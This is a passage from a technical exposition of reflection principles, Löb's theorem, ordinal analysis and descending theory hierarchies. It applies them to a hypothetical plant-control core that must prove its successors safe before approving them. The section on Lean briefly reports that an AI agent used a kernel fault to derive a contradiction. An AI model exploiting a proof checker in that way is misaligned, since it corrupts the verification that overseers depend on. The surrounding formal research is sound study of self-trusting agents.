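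A core that starts from T+ω can approve a successor that uses T+n for any whole number n it chooses. Choosing T+1,000,000, for example, leaves a million further approvals. No number fixed at the start limits the length of the chain, but the first approval sets a limit. The core can't put off the choice by approving a successor that will pick its own whole number later. To do that, it would have to prove that T+n is consistent for every n. This would amount to proving its own system, T+ω, consistent, because any contradiction in T+ω would use only finitely many axioms and so would already appear in some T+n. Starting from ω·2 allows two choices of a whole number, and starting from ω² lets the first core choose how many such choices will follow.

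Adding local reflection, Rfn(T), to T is enough to prove everything in T+ω. If φ is "T is inconsistent", the axiom □φ → φ shows that T does not prove φ, because T with Rfn(T) proves that T is consistent. So T+1 is consistent. The same argument with "T+1 is inconsistent" as φ shows that T+2 is consistent, and so on for every T+n. An engineer who wants many approvals can therefore get them by adding Rfn(T).

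None of this helps with the second reactor's new mathematical axiom, the case where faithfulness failed. To approve a successor with that axiom, the old core must prove the successor's theory consistent, so its own theory must already be stronger than the successor's. The engineers would have to anticipate the axiom's strength when they chose the starting level.

### Ordinals and Goodstein's theorem

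Ordinals also measure how much induction a theory can prove. By ordinary induction, a property holds of every whole number if it holds of each one whenever it holds of all smaller ones. Transfinite induction applies the same rule along a longer ordering. Gerhard Gentzen showed that PA can prove transfinite induction along every ordinal below ε₀ but not along ε₀ itself, which is the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. PA's *proof-theoretic ordinal* is therefore ε₀. The plant axioms only describe a calculation, so T has the same ordinal.

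Adding consistency axioms to PA does not raise its proof-theoretic ordinal, because adding true Π₁ sentences never does. Local reflection, Rfn(T), doesn't raise the ordinal either. If T proves φ, then T already proves □φ → φ. If T does not prove φ, then "T does not prove φ" is a true Π₁ sentence that implies □φ → φ. Every axiom of Rfn(T) therefore follows from T and a true Π₁ sentence. A core that descends from T+3 to T loses consistency statements, but its ordinal stays at ε₀.

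Uniform reflection raises a theory's proof-theoretic ordinal. PA has the ordinal ε₀, and PA with RFN(PA) has ε₁, the next solution of ω^x = x. A second round of uniform reflection raises it to ε₂, and so on. If the engineers build the tower from uniform reflection so that cores can approve successors for goals such as "eventually returns to normal", each successor has a lower ordinal than the core that approved it.

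After the last of these drops, a theorem about whole numbers can no longer be proved. A *Goodstein sequence* starts with a number written in base 2, with its exponents also written in base 2. The first step replaces every 2 with a 3 and subtracts 1. The result is written in base 3 in the same way, the next step replaces every 3 with a 4 and subtracts 1, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, which is 2², it goes to 3³ − 1 = 26, then 41, 60 and 83, and it keeps growing for a very long time. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence eventually reaches 0. Starting from 4, the number of steps has about 121 million digits.

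Goodstein's proof replaces the base with ω at each stage, so 4 becomes ω^ω, 26 becomes ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2, and 41 becomes ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1. Changing the base doesn't change the ordinal, but subtracting 1 lowers it. The ordinals all lie below ε₀ and cannot decrease forever, so the sequence must end.

PA proves that the Goodstein sequence from any particular starting number ends, and it also proves "for every n, PA proves that the sequence from n ends". But Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA does not prove "for every n, the sequence from n ends". Uniform reflection removes the inner "PA proves", which gives the theorem. Reflection for Σ₁ sentences is enough, because "the sequence from n ends" is a Σ₁ sentence. Adding consistency axioms, however many, would not be enough, because they are Π₁ sentences and PA cannot prove the theorem even with every true Π₁ sentence as an axiom.

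Suppose the plant has a maintenance routine that works through the Goodstein sequence from a number set by the last disturbance, then reopens a valve. A core whose theory is T with RFN(T) can prove that the valve will always reopen. It can approve a successor that uses T, but that successor can prove only that the valve will reopen after any given disturbance, not that it will reopen after every disturbance.

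### Turing's and Feferman's transfinite theories

Alan Turing was the first to extend a theory in this way along the ordinals, in his 1939 work on ordinal logics. He hoped that enough steps would overcome the incompleteness that Gödel had proved for any single theory. Pakhomov and colleagues describe his version as an iteration of local reflection. Turing proved that for every true Π₁ sentence φ, some tower over PA proves φ by level ω+1. He conjectured that the same held for every true sentence of arithmetic. In 1962, Solomon Feferman refuted this for local reflection but proved that, with uniform reflection, every true arithmetical sentence is provable at some level no higher than ω^(ω^(ω+1)).

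Turing's theorem depends on how one describes the ordinal, so it may not give a machine the access to all of arithmetic that it seems to. To list the axioms of T+ω, a machine needs a program that lists the levels below ω. Many programs do this, and the theorem uses a peculiar one. The argument below uses only consistency axioms.

1. Let φ be ∀n R(n). On its nth call, the program checks R(0) up to R(n). If all hold, it outputs level n. If one fails, it outputs the level just above its own entire list. (A program can refer to its own code, as in the proof by Moser and colleagues.)
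2. Let U be the theory that combines all the listed levels. If φ is true, the list is 0, 1, 2 and so on, and U is T+ω.
3. If φ is false, the list contains the level just above U, so U includes the axiom that U is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, U is then inconsistent.
4. T can follow this reasoning, so T proves that if φ is false, U is inconsistent.
5. The next level adds the axiom that U is consistent, and therefore proves φ.

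The last level proves φ whether or not φ is true. If φ is false, the program does not describe an ordinal, and the theory built from it is inconsistent. To know that the program describes ω, one must already know φ. If the plant's core accepted such a program from a planner as a description of ω+1 without requiring a proof, the planner could get any command passed.

Feferman's theorem has the same limitation, which a new proof by Pakhomov and colleagues makes plain. For any arithmetical sentence φ, they construct a computable ordering that has no infinite descending sequence exactly when φ is true. Iterating uniform reflection one step past the end of this ordering proves transfinite induction along it, which in turn proves φ. Someone must therefore know that φ is true to know that the ordering is an ordinal. They also show that ω+1 rounds suffice for every true sentence of the form ∀∃∀ if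 any computable ordering is allowed. The least number of rounds is therefore a poor measure of how hard a sentence is to prove, because the description of the ordering can contain most of the information. In the usual notations for ordinals, the number of rounds does reflect strength.

Pakhomov and colleagues point out that no single description works for every true Π₁ sentence, because it would yield a consistent theory with a computer-listable set of axioms that proves them all, and no such theory exists. Feferman also found paths through Kleene's 𝒪, a system of notations for all the computable ordinals, along which uniform reflection proves every arithmetical truth. However, according to *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021), none of these paths has even a Σ¹₁ definition, a kind of definition far more permissive than any program. Feferman stressed that the results have limited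 value in explaining how anyone could come to know these truths.

The engineers therefore have to build in a notation that they can see is well-ordered, such as the standard one for ordinals below ε₀. This fixes the height of the tower before the first core starts, and every chain of approvals goes down from there.

### What proof assistants assume about themselves

Developers of proof assistants face the same choice when they verify a proof assistant within its own logic. In 2006, John Harrison did this for HOL Light, another member of the higher-order logic family. He proved in HOL that HOL without its axiom of infinity is sound. To prove full HOL sound, he added an axiom asserting that a larger universe of sets exists. HOL without infinity, HOL, and HOL with the larger universe form a tower of three levels, and the lowest is much weaker than the middle one. Without the axiom of infinity,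 HOL cannot construct the natural numbers, so if a HOL core could approve only a successor using this weaker logic, the successor could not do general arithmetic. A smaller reduction in strength would work in principle, since HOL also proves the consistency of arithmetic with sets up to any fixed level.

In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic Semantics, Soundness, and a Verified Implementation*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues (2016) extended Harrison's proof to cover the rules for making definitions, and verified an implementation of the kernel. To avoid his extra axiom, they separated the claim that HOL's rules preserve truth in every model from the claim that HOL is consistent. HOL can prove the first claim about itself, because that claim does not require any model to exist. Proving the second does require a model, so they stated the existence of a suitable universe of sets as a hypothesis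 of their theorem. Without any hypothesis, they proved HOL consistent only with the axiom of infinity left out, as Harrison had done. The conditional theorem is not enough for a core, which would have to prove the hypothesis before it could use the conclusion.

Rocq, formerly called Coq, has a verified checker for its own proofs in the MetaRocq project. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* notes that the checker relies on two outside assumptions. Its soundness proof assumes that the checker's calculations terminate, and proving this usually takes axioms about as strong as those needed to prove the logic consistent. The project also takes as an axiom that the guard checker for recursive definitions, which has been a source of soundness bugs, works correctly. MetaRocq cannot yet check Rocq's standard library because it lacks some features of the full system.

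Lean4Lean is a checker for the proof assistant Lean, written in Lean. It can check the whole of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, taking about 32 per cent longer than the original C++ kernel. Carneiro has verified the main body of the checker for a fixed collection of definitions, but not the function that adds new definitions or anything involving inductive types. Parts of the verification rest on conjectures about Lean's typing rules, which he had published as theorems before an error turned up in the proof. He still believes the conjectures, and the argument for Lean's soundness does not need them. But as of January 2026 nobody had formalised that argument, according to *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (2026), the page for a talk at the programming languages conference POPL.

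Carneiro uses a counter to avoid the question of termination. Some of Lean's calculations are known to run forever, so his checker allows 1,000 nested calls, which is enough for Mathlib, and then reports an error. The plant's core could do the same, since stopping early only means rejecting a proof.

The verification has exposed a serious bug. Lean stores a 20-bit count with each expression to record which variables remain open. Very deep nesting could overflow the count, and the program then continued with the value 0, treating the expression as if it had no open variables. Carneiro could use this to prove that two different universes of types are the same. Lean's developers fixed the bug, although he considers the repair incomplete. Kang and Kim report further kernel fixes in 2026, including one for a fault that an AI agent had used to derive a contradiction. These were faults in programs,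 and no stronger axiom would have prevented them. They are probably a more immediate danger to a working core than an inconsistent theory.

To prove Lean's logic consistent, Carneiro assumes ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, plus the existence of n *inaccessible cardinals* for each whole number n. An inaccessible cardinal is a size so large that the sets built below it satisfy ZFC. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026) describes Lean as equally strong as ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. That wording could mislead, because a single axiom saying "there are infinitely many" is stronger than a separate axiom for each n. ZFC with the single axiom proves that ZFC with the separate axioms is consistent, just as T+(ω+1) proves T+ω consistent.

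Lean has the strength of the separate axioms, so its position resembles that of T+ω. Each Lean proof mentions only finitely many universes of types, and for any fixed number of universes, Lean can in principle prove that its logic restricted to that many is consistent. A core built on Lean could therefore approve a successor limited to a thousand universes, which could approve one limited to somewhat fewer, but the core could not approve a successor that uses all of Lean.

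## Descending hierarchies with no last theory

Each theory in a tower is built from the theories below it, so any descent through the tower ends after finitely many steps. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff tried a list with a first theory but no last one. The first core uses T₀, its successor uses T₁, the next uses T₂, and each theory is defined by its trust in the one that follows. If such a list works, every core can approve a successor.

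The published constructions start from PA. The plant axioms only describe a calculation, so the engineers can add them to every theory in the list and the arguments below still hold.

### The naive version

In the simplest definition, Tₙ is PA plus uniform reflection for the next theory. For every formula φ(x) it has the axiom

∀x (□ₙ₊₁φ(x) → φ(x)),

where □ₙ₊₁ means provability in Tₙ₊₁. The definition looks circular, because every theory refers to a later one and there is no last theory to start from. Stiennon, in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, wrote up a proof, mostly by Will Sawin, that exactly one sequence of theories fits a definition of this kind. So the list exists, but all of its theories are inconsistent.

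T₀ is inconsistent because the theories are too much alike. Raising every index in a T₀ proof by one turns it into a T₁ proof. Where the old proof used the axiom that T₁'s theorems are true, the new one uses the same axiom about T₂, which T₁ has. T₀ can prove that this conversion works, so it can prove that T₁ proves whatever T₀ proves. Since T₀ also has the axiom that T₁'s theorems are true, it can prove that its own theorems are true. By Löb's theorem, it then proves everything.

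Taken literally, this rewriting has a gap, because a proof might use a fact about one particular index, such as that 1 is odd, and that fact can fail when the index increases. The following argument avoids rewriting proofs. Let Q be the sentence "for every n, Tₙ is inconsistent".

1. Suppose that PA proves Q. Every Tₙ contains PA, so every Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent.
2. Every Tₙ also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, by the reflection axiom for 0 = 1.
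3. So every Tₙ is inconsistent, which is what Q says.
4. PA can carry out steps 1 to 3, so it proves "if PA proves Q, then Q". By Löb's theorem, PA proves Q.
5. PA proves only true sentences, so every theory in the list is inconsistent.

### Herreshoff's condition

Herreshoff's repair was to put a condition in front of each reflection axiom. Let ψ(n) be the sentence "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in ZF", where ZF is the standard set theory ZFC without the axiom of choice. Tₙ is now PA plus, for every formula φ(x), the axiom

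ψ(n) → ∀x (□ₙ₊₁φ(x) → φ(x)).

If ZF is consistent, ψ(n) is true for every n. PA can prove each of these sentences separately, by decoding n and checking that it is not a proof of a contradiction in ZF. Tₙ can then drop the condition, which gives it full uniform reflection for Tₙ₊₁ and hence line 3 of the original argument. The core with index n can approve a successor with index n + 1, which can approve the next. Checking the condition takes almost no computation, since the index has only about 20 binary digits after a million upgrades.

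But PA cannot prove the general sentence "for every n, ψ(n)", which means that ZF is consistent. ZF proves everything that PA proves, so if PA proved this sentence, ZF would prove its own consistency. The condition never blocks an approval, but PA cannot prove this. The argument for Q therefore fails at step 2, where PA had to prove that every Tₙ trusts its successor.

### The first false line

The new theories still need a consistency proof. We can consider what would follow if one of the statements in the list ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2), … were false.

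1. Work in ZF, and suppose that ZF is inconsistent. Some number then codes a ZF proof of 0 = 1. Let N be the smallest such number, so that ψ(N) is the first false line.
2. PA can decode N and prove that ψ(N) is false. The extra axioms of T_N all begin "if ψ(N)", so they add nothing, and T_N proves exactly what PA proves.
3. The line before it, ψ(N−1), is true, so the theory with index N−1 is PA with one round of uniform reflection. The theory before that has two rounds, and so on back to T₀, which has N rounds.
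4. ZF can construct the set of natural numbers, show that PA's axioms are true there, and show that each round of reflection adds only true axioms. So T₀ is consistent.
5. ZF has now proved that if ZF is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent. Turned round, if T₀ is inconsistent, ZF is consistent.
6. Leave ZF, and suppose that T₀ really were inconsistent. ZF could check the contradiction line by line, so it would prove that T₀ is inconsistent. By step 5, ZF would then prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem ZF would be inconsistent.
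7. So if ZF is consistent, T₀ is too. If T₁ were inconsistent, T₀ would prove that by checking the contradiction, although T₀ also proves that T₁ is consistent. So T₁ is consistent, and the same step carries over to T₂ and every later theory.

The engineers therefore need one assumption from outside, that ZF is consistent, and it covers every generation.

Visser (1988) described a hierarchy of this kind in *A descending hierarchy of reflection principles*, 25 years before Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, reconstruct it with almost the same condition, under which the trust lasts as long as no number up to n codes a contradiction in ZF. Visser wanted a case study of provability claims that have no ground. Ascending towers grow by continued reflection on what one already accepts, but descending hierarchies, in his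 words, "rest on presumption". T₀ asserts reflection for T₁, T₁ asserts it for T₂, and no theory further along supplies a reason for any of these assertions. The engineers have a reason in the proof from ZF's consistency, but none of the cores can use it.

### A false theorem in every theory

A small change to the argument for Q shows the repair's drawback. Let Q′ be the sentence "for every n, Tₙ proves that ZF is inconsistent".

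1. Suppose that PA proves Q′. Choose any n, and reason in Tₙ with the temporary assumption that ZF is consistent.
2. By Q′, Tₙ₊₁ proves that ZF is inconsistent. By the assumption, ψ(n) holds, so what Tₙ₊₁ proves is true. So ZF is inconsistent, contrary to the assumption.
3. Tₙ therefore proves, without the assumption, that ZF is inconsistent. Since n was arbitrary, Q′ holds.
4. PA can carry out this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves Q′, and Q′ is true.

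If ZF is consistent, every theory in the hierarchy has a false theorem, so the standard model is not a model of any of them. T₀ proves that there is a least number N for which ψ(N) is false, but for each ordinary number n, it also proves that N ≠ n. Together with step 2 of the consistency proof, the existence of such an N lets T₀ prove that its sequence of successors is finite, although the sequence is actually infinite. This is because the core with index N would have only PA and could not approve another core of its kind.

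A different ψ would not help. The argument for Q′ uses nothing about ZF, so if the designer chooses any condition that never fails, every theory in the hierarchy will prove that the condition fails somewhere.

The cores still never pass a command that breaks the plant's pressure limit, because Safe(c) is a Π₁ sentence and a consistent theory that contains PA proves only true Π₁ sentences. This guarantee does not cover a goal such as "the pressure eventually returns to normal". Any of the cores would accept a command that restores normal pressure only after a search finds a contradiction in ZF, and the plant would wait forever. A core using T*, the theory with the false axiom "T is inconsistent", had the same fault, but a parent with a sound theory had approved that core, whereas here the first core already has the fault.

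The false theorem also gets in the way of better upgrades. Suppose the second reactor needs mathematics from ZF, and the planner proposes a core that reasons in ZF. An ordinary core using PA and the plant axioms would merely lack a proof that the new core is safe. A core using Tₙ can prove that ZF yields a derivation for every command, including the one that shuts the relief valve and runs the burner at full power. Adding the axiom that ZF is consistent would make Tₙ inconsistent, so the engineers would have to replace the core's theory from outside.

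### Why the ordinals stay the same

Löb's theorem still applies, so each successor is strictly weaker than its parent. Tₙ proves everything that Tₙ₊₁ proves, because it can check any given proof in Tₙ₊₁ and then apply reflection. It also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, which Tₙ₊₁ cannot prove. But no sequence of ordinals decreases forever, so the theories' proof-theoretic ordinals must all be equal from some index onward.

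An original count, which needs checking, suggests that the theories' ordinals are equal from the start. Every theory in the list contains PA, so every Tₙ has uniform reflection for PA. Since Tₙ₊₁ has this too, and Tₙ has reflection for Tₙ₊₁, Tₙ gets a second round of reflection. Repeating the step gives every theory every finite number of rounds. Because k rounds raise PA's ordinal from ε₀ to ε_k, each theory proves induction along every ordinal below ε_ω, the limit of ε₀, ε₁, ε₂ and so on. None proves induction along ε_ω itself in the usual notation. Tₙ proves that it is PA with some finite number of rounds, and induction along ε_ω would prove all such theories consistent, so Tₙ would prove its own consistency. All the theories therefore have the ordinal ε_ω.

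One practical gain is that later cores can still prove Goodstein's theorem. In Herreshoff's hierarchy, the ten-thousandth core can prove as easily as the first that the maintenance routine always reopens the valve, whereas the last core in a tower built from uniform reflection can no longer prove this.

However, equal ordinals are weaker evidence than they seem. *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (Pakhomov and Walsh, 2018) uses a common definition, under which a theory's ordinal is the limit of the lengths of all the orderings it proves well-founded, with no restriction to a standard notation. Take any computable well-ordering, however long, and cut it off at the first number that codes a contradiction in ZF. If ZF is consistent, nothing is cut off. But Tₙ proves that such a number exists, so it proves that the ordering is finite and therefore well-founded. By this measure, every Tₙ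 has the largest ordinal that computable orderings allow because of its false theorem.

In the tower, a core could not approve a return to its predecessor or hand its valves to another core at the same level. Both restrictions still hold for the theories, but there is no last theory, so using a new index does not bring a core closer to running out. If an upgrade turns out badly, the new core can bring back the old program with the next unused index. If two reactors have cores with the same index, one core can raise its own index by one, and the other can then approve it.

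### Two versions of reflective coherence

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also claimed that the hierarchy achieves reflectively coherent quantified belief, their requirement for statements about all numbers. Weaver proved that no consistent theory containing PA can have this property, and every Tₙ is such a theory.

The two claims concern provability in different theories. In the hierarchy, if Tₙ proves "for every x, Tₙ₊₁ proves φ(x)", then by uniform reflection Tₙ also proves "for every x, φ(x)". Weaver's theorem concerns a theory that draws the same conclusion from "for every x, this theory proves φ(x)".

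His counterexample shows how they differ. Let φ(x) again be "x does not code a T₀-proof of 0 = 1". T₀ proves that T₀ proves every instance, because if x codes no such proof, T₀ can check this, and if x does code one, T₀ is inconsistent and proves everything. To use reflection, T₀ would have to show that T₁ proves every instance. T₁ can also check that x codes no such proof, but if x does code one, T₁ need not be inconsistent, so the second case fails. If φ(x) is about T₁-proofs instead, both cases work, and T₀ concludes that T₁ is consistent, which is true and harmless.

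So Weaver is right about the requirement as stated, but Yudkowsky and Herreshoff are right about a version of it that is about proofs in the next theory. That version is the relevant one when a core judges a successor, because the proofs in question are the successor's. It also helps with some of the core's own reasoning. Suppose a core has shown that PA and the plant axioms prove "the pressure is below the limit at step x" for each x separately. The next theory contains those axioms, so the core can conclude that the pressure is below the limit at every step. It could not conclude this if the separate proofs needed the full strength of its own theory.

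### A hierarchy of sound theories

At a MIRI workshop in December 2013, Benja Fallenstein and Paul Christiano found a hierarchy without the false theorem. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, replaced reflection for every formula with a single consistency axiom:

Tₙ = PA + (ψ(n) → Con(Tₙ₊₁)).

Here ψ(n) is the statement that n does not code a contradiction in ZFC. PA proves each ψ(n) as before, so each Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. The consistency proof also works as before, with consistency axioms replacing rounds of reflection. If ψ(N) were the first false instance, T_N would be equivalent to PA, the theory before it to PA + Con(PA), and so on back to T₀. ZFC proves that all of these theories are consistent.

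These theories have the standard model. Tₙ adds only one axiom to PA, that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent if ψ(n) holds. Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, so all of Tₙ's axioms are true and Tₙ is sound. In Herreshoff's hierarchy, the corresponding axioms are that Tₙ₊₁'s theorems are true. They hold only if Tₙ₊₁ is sound, which requires Tₙ₊₂ to be sound, and so on without end. The consistency proof does not establish this soundness, because consistent theories can have false theorems.

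The argument for Q′ also fails. Its second step infers "ZF is inconsistent" from "Tₙ₊₁ proves that ZF is inconsistent". Knowing that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent justifies such an inference only for Π₁ sentences, and the inconsistency of ZF or ZFC is a Σ₁ sentence.

The same limitation determines which goals the hierarchy supports. If Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, its Π₁ theorems are true, and Tₙ can prove this by the argument used for the pressure limit. A core can therefore approve a successor whenever the goal is Π₁. Fallenstein's example is "do not destroy the world", provided that a bounded computation can settle whether the world has survived up to any given time. Staying within the pressure limit is also a Π₁ goal, so the plant's core can have an endless line of approved successors, all with sound theories. It can't approve a successor on the ground that the pressure will eventually return to normal,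 because the parent has no proof that the successor's theorems about that goal are true, even though they are.

Fallenstein proved that the ordinals are equal from some index onward, and conjectured that they all equal PA's. The conjecture holds because each Tₙ is PA plus one true Π₁ sentence, and adding true Π₁ sentences never raises the ordinal. So every theory has the ordinal ε₀, and each generation loses only some consistency statements.

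The assumption from outside can be much weaker than the consistency of ZFC. Fallenstein remarked that ψ can refer to T₀ itself. Let ψ(n) say that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T₀, and suppose that T₀ were inconsistent, with N the smallest number that codes such a proof. Then T_N would be equivalent to PA, and T₀ would be equivalent to PA with N successive consistency axioms, which would therefore be inconsistent too. So if PA, PA + Con(PA) and all the later finite levels are consistent, T₀ is also consistent.

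### The classical limits

The logician Haim Gaifman asked whether a computable sequence of consistent theories could have each theory prove the next one consistent. As Łełyk and Walsh recount, Harvey Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay showed that such a sequence exists and that its theories can all be sound. But they also showed that PA cannot prove the single general statement "for every n, Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent" for any such sequence.

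Fallenstein's sequence is an example of the first part. The second part does not rule it out, because PA can verify the descent at any given index but does not prove it for all indices at once. Such a proof would require the consistency of ZFC. The argument for Q proves the second part, since the only fact it used about the naive hierarchy was that PA could prove the descent for all indices.

The cores cannot prove that the line is endless either. If ψ(N) were false, T_N would be no stronger than PA and could not prove the next theory consistent. A core that proved the line endless would therefore also prove ZFC consistent. But ZFC proves every theorem of Fallenstein's theories, so ZFC would then prove its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent. Herreshoff's first core proves that its line will end, which is false, while Fallenstein's core does not settle whether its line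 will end.

Pakhomov and Walsh examined what happens when each theory proves something stronger about the next. A theory is *Σ₂-sound* if all its theorems of the form ∃m ∀n R(m, n) are true, where a computation can check R. The table shows what is possible at each level.

| What each theory proves about the next | A goal this supports | Is there a computable sequence whose theories all have the property? |
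|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The pressure stays below the limit | Yes, for example Fallenstein's |
| Σ₁-soundness | After every disturbance, the pressure returns to normal | Yes |
| Σ₂-soundness | After every disturbance, the pressure returns to normal and then stays there for good | No |

The sequence in the second row consists of extensions of elementary arithmetic, which is weaker than PA. It offers some hope for goals that only have to be achieved eventually, although the lack of a deadline creates a difficulty of its own.

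The impossibility result in the last row needs no assumption about what PA proves. The proof below starts from PA, which simplifies it slightly.

1. Let D be the sentence "there is a computable sequence of theories containing PA in which the first is Σ₂-sound and each proves the next Σ₂-sound". Assume D, and let T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on be such a sequence.
2. "From T₁ onward, each theory proves the next Σ₂-sound" says that for every index there is a proof. It is therefore a true Π₂ sentence. Call it E.
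3. T₀ with E added is consistent. Otherwise T₀ would prove that E is false, which would be a false Σ₂ theorem.
4. T₀ proves that T₁ is Σ₂-sound. So T₀ with E proves D, with the sequence that starts at T₁ as its example.
5. T₀ contains PA, so PA with D is consistent. The whole argument can be carried out in PA with D, which therefore proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent, so D is false.

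Step 3 fails for theories that are only consistent or Σ₁-sound, because such theories can refute a true Π₂ sentence such as E. The second part of the answer to Gaifman fills the same gap with PA's proof of the whole descent.

The theorem also implies that no cleverer condition could give Herreshoff's hierarchy a standard model. Full uniform reflection for Tₙ₊₁ implies that Tₙ₊₁ is Σ₂-sound. If any theory in such a hierarchy were sound, all the later ones would be sound too, and the hierarchy from that point on would be a sequence the theorem rules out. Therefore, every theory in a computable hierarchy with full reflection for the next theory is unsound.

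Łełyk and Walsh dropped the requirement that the sequence be computable and found that sequences for Σ₂-soundness then exist under some ways of describing them. In one, a single program could take any theory's index and list the sentences that are not axioms of that theory. Some program can also list the axioms of each theory taken alone, but no single program can do this for every theory from its index, so the plant's core could not work out which axioms its successor should have.

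## Parametric polymorphism

In Herreshoff's hierarchy, every core uses a different theory, and each theory has a false theorem. Fallenstein found a way for all the cores to use a single theory without a false theorem. The theory has an extra symbol, κ, for a whole number that the axioms don't specify. In this theory, proving that a statement is provable establishes that statement only with κ lowered by one. Fallenstein named this *parametric polymorphism*, after the programming term for code that works unchanged on many types of data.

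### One theory for every value of κ

Let T be PA with the plant axioms, and add the constant κ to its language, so that induction also covers formulas that mention κ. The theory Tκ consists of T and, for every formula φ(x), the axiom

∀x (κ > 0 and □φ(x) → φ(x)[κ−1]).

Here □ means provability in Tκ itself, and φ(x)[κ−1] is φ(x) with κ−1 in place of every κ. For example, suppose Tκ proves "the pressure is below the limit at step κ". If κ is above 0, the axiom gives "the pressure is below the limit at step κ−1". If φ doesn't mention κ, the axiom is ordinary uniform reflection, conditional on κ > 0. The definition of Tκ can refer to Tκ because a program that lists the axioms can refer to its own code.

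If T's axioms are true in the standard model, then every theorem of Tκ is true there too, whatever number κ stands for. The proof is by induction on that number.

1. Let κ name 0. The condition κ > 0 is false, so the new axioms are all trivially true.
2. Suppose that every theorem of Tκ is true when κ names n. Now let κ name n+1, and consider a new axiom for a particular number m.
3. If Tκ does not prove φ(m), the axiom is trivially true for m.
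4. If Tκ does prove φ(m), then φ(m) is true when κ names n, by the supposition in line 2. When κ names n+1, κ−1 names n, so φ(m)[κ−1] is true.
5. All the axioms are therefore true when κ names n+1, and so are all the theorems.

Line 4 depends on the fact that a proof is a string of symbols, so whether Tκ proves φ(m) is unaffected by which number κ names.

Fallenstein needed several attempts to find the right axioms. Those in an early account, *How to cheat Löb's Theorem*, covered only sentences without a free variable. They let the theory trust a proof about one particular program, but the argument needed the statement "for every program p, if there is a proof that p is safe for κ steps, then p is safe for κ−1 steps". This is the difference between local and uniform reflection, and Fallenstein got the uniform version by allowing a free variable in φ.

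The same account explains the name. Some programming languages forbid applying a function to itself, because a function must be one level above its inputs. But if the language lets the programmer leave the level unspecified, one definition of the function "return the input unchanged" works at every level, and the function can then take itself as input. Tκ similarly leaves the number of rounds of reflection unspecified.

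### Safe for the next κ steps

The plant's core needs a new acceptance rule. Suppose each command now sets the valves and the burner for one time step and names the program that will choose the next command. An upgrade names a new program, and a core that stays in charge names itself. If the program in charge passes no command, the plant shuts down. Suppose also that T proves that if the pressure starts below the limit, a shutdown keeps it there.

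Safe(t, c, n) is the sentence "if the core issues c at time t, the pressure is below the limit at every step from t+1 to t+n, whatever the planner proposes later". Safe(t, c, 0) is true because it covers no steps. At time t, the core issues c only after checking a Tκ-proof of Safe(t, c, κ).

Suppose c hands control to a child with the same theory and rule. The planner can prove Safe(t, c, κ) in Tκ as follows.

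1. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove, so assume that κ is above 0.
2. The valve settings in c keep the pressure below the limit at step t+1. Simulating one step proves this.
3. At time t+1, the child either shuts the plant down, which is safe, or passes a command d. In the second case, it has checked a Tκ-proof of Safe(t+1, d, κ).
4. By the reflection axiom, Safe(t+1, d, κ−1) is true.
5. This covers the steps from t+2 to t+κ, because (t+1) + (κ−1) = t+κ. Line 2 covers step t+1.
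6. So Safe(t, c, κ) is true.

The parent needs safety up to step t+κ. The reflection axiom shortens the child's guarantee by one step, but the child also starts one step later, so its guarantee still extends to step t+κ. The proof doesn't require predicting what the child will pass, and its length doesn't depend on κ.

The table follows three generations that act at times 0, 1 and 2. For its last column, suppose that κ names 10.

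| Core | Acts at time | Theory | Its rule requires a proof of safety for | Steps the first core can count on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | Tκ | the next κ steps | 1 to 10 |
| Second | 1 | Tκ | the next κ steps | 2 to 10 |
| Third | 2 | Tκ | the next κ steps | 3 to 10 |

With κ equal to 10, the second core's rule would cover steps 2 to 11. The first core can use the second core's proofs only with κ lowered to 9, which covers steps 2 to 10, and the third core's proofs only with κ lowered to 8. But when the second core takes over, it uses the full κ of 10 and looks ahead to step 11. The wording of the theory and the rule is the same in every generation.

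The actual guarantee never shrinks either. If Tκ proves that a command is safe for the next κ steps, that theorem is true whatever number κ stands for. The command is therefore safe for any number of steps, and the pressure stays below the limit forever.

In *How to cheat Löb's Theorem*, Fallenstein applied the idea to a game. The player starts with a score of one, and in each round an opponent presents a program. The player can take the winnings, self-destruct and lose everything, or double the score and let that program make the next choice. A program is safe for n steps if no chain of at most n programs, each accepted by the one before, ends in self-destruction. A player that relies on a tower of reflection principles runs out of levels, but one that uses κ can accept a copy of itself, or a copy with a larger limit on its search for proofs.

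A program can also accept itself by recognising its own code. Fallenstein thought this would not help with interesting self-modifications, but Wei Dai, another contributor to the discussion, extended the trick further than expected. Wei Dai asked for a problem that parametric polymorphism could solve and self-recognition could not, and Fallenstein did not yet have one. This matters for the plant because the engineers could avoid a special theory if a special clause covered all the upgrades they wanted, and the clause for faithful checkers already covers many of them.

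### Why Löb's theorem does not apply

By Löb's theorem, a theory that proves □A → A also proves A. For a false sentence such as 0 = 1, Tκ proves this implication only under the assumption κ > 0. Tκ therefore proves "if κ > 0, then Tκ is consistent". This does not lead to a contradiction, because Tκ cannot prove κ > 0.

Absorbing the condition into A, by letting A be the sentence "κ is 0", does not make Löb's theorem applicable through reflection. The theorem requires a proof of "if Tκ proves that κ is 0, then κ is 0", but each use of the reflection axiom lowers κ by one inside the conclusion, so it yields only "if Tκ proves that κ is 0, then κ is 0 or 1".

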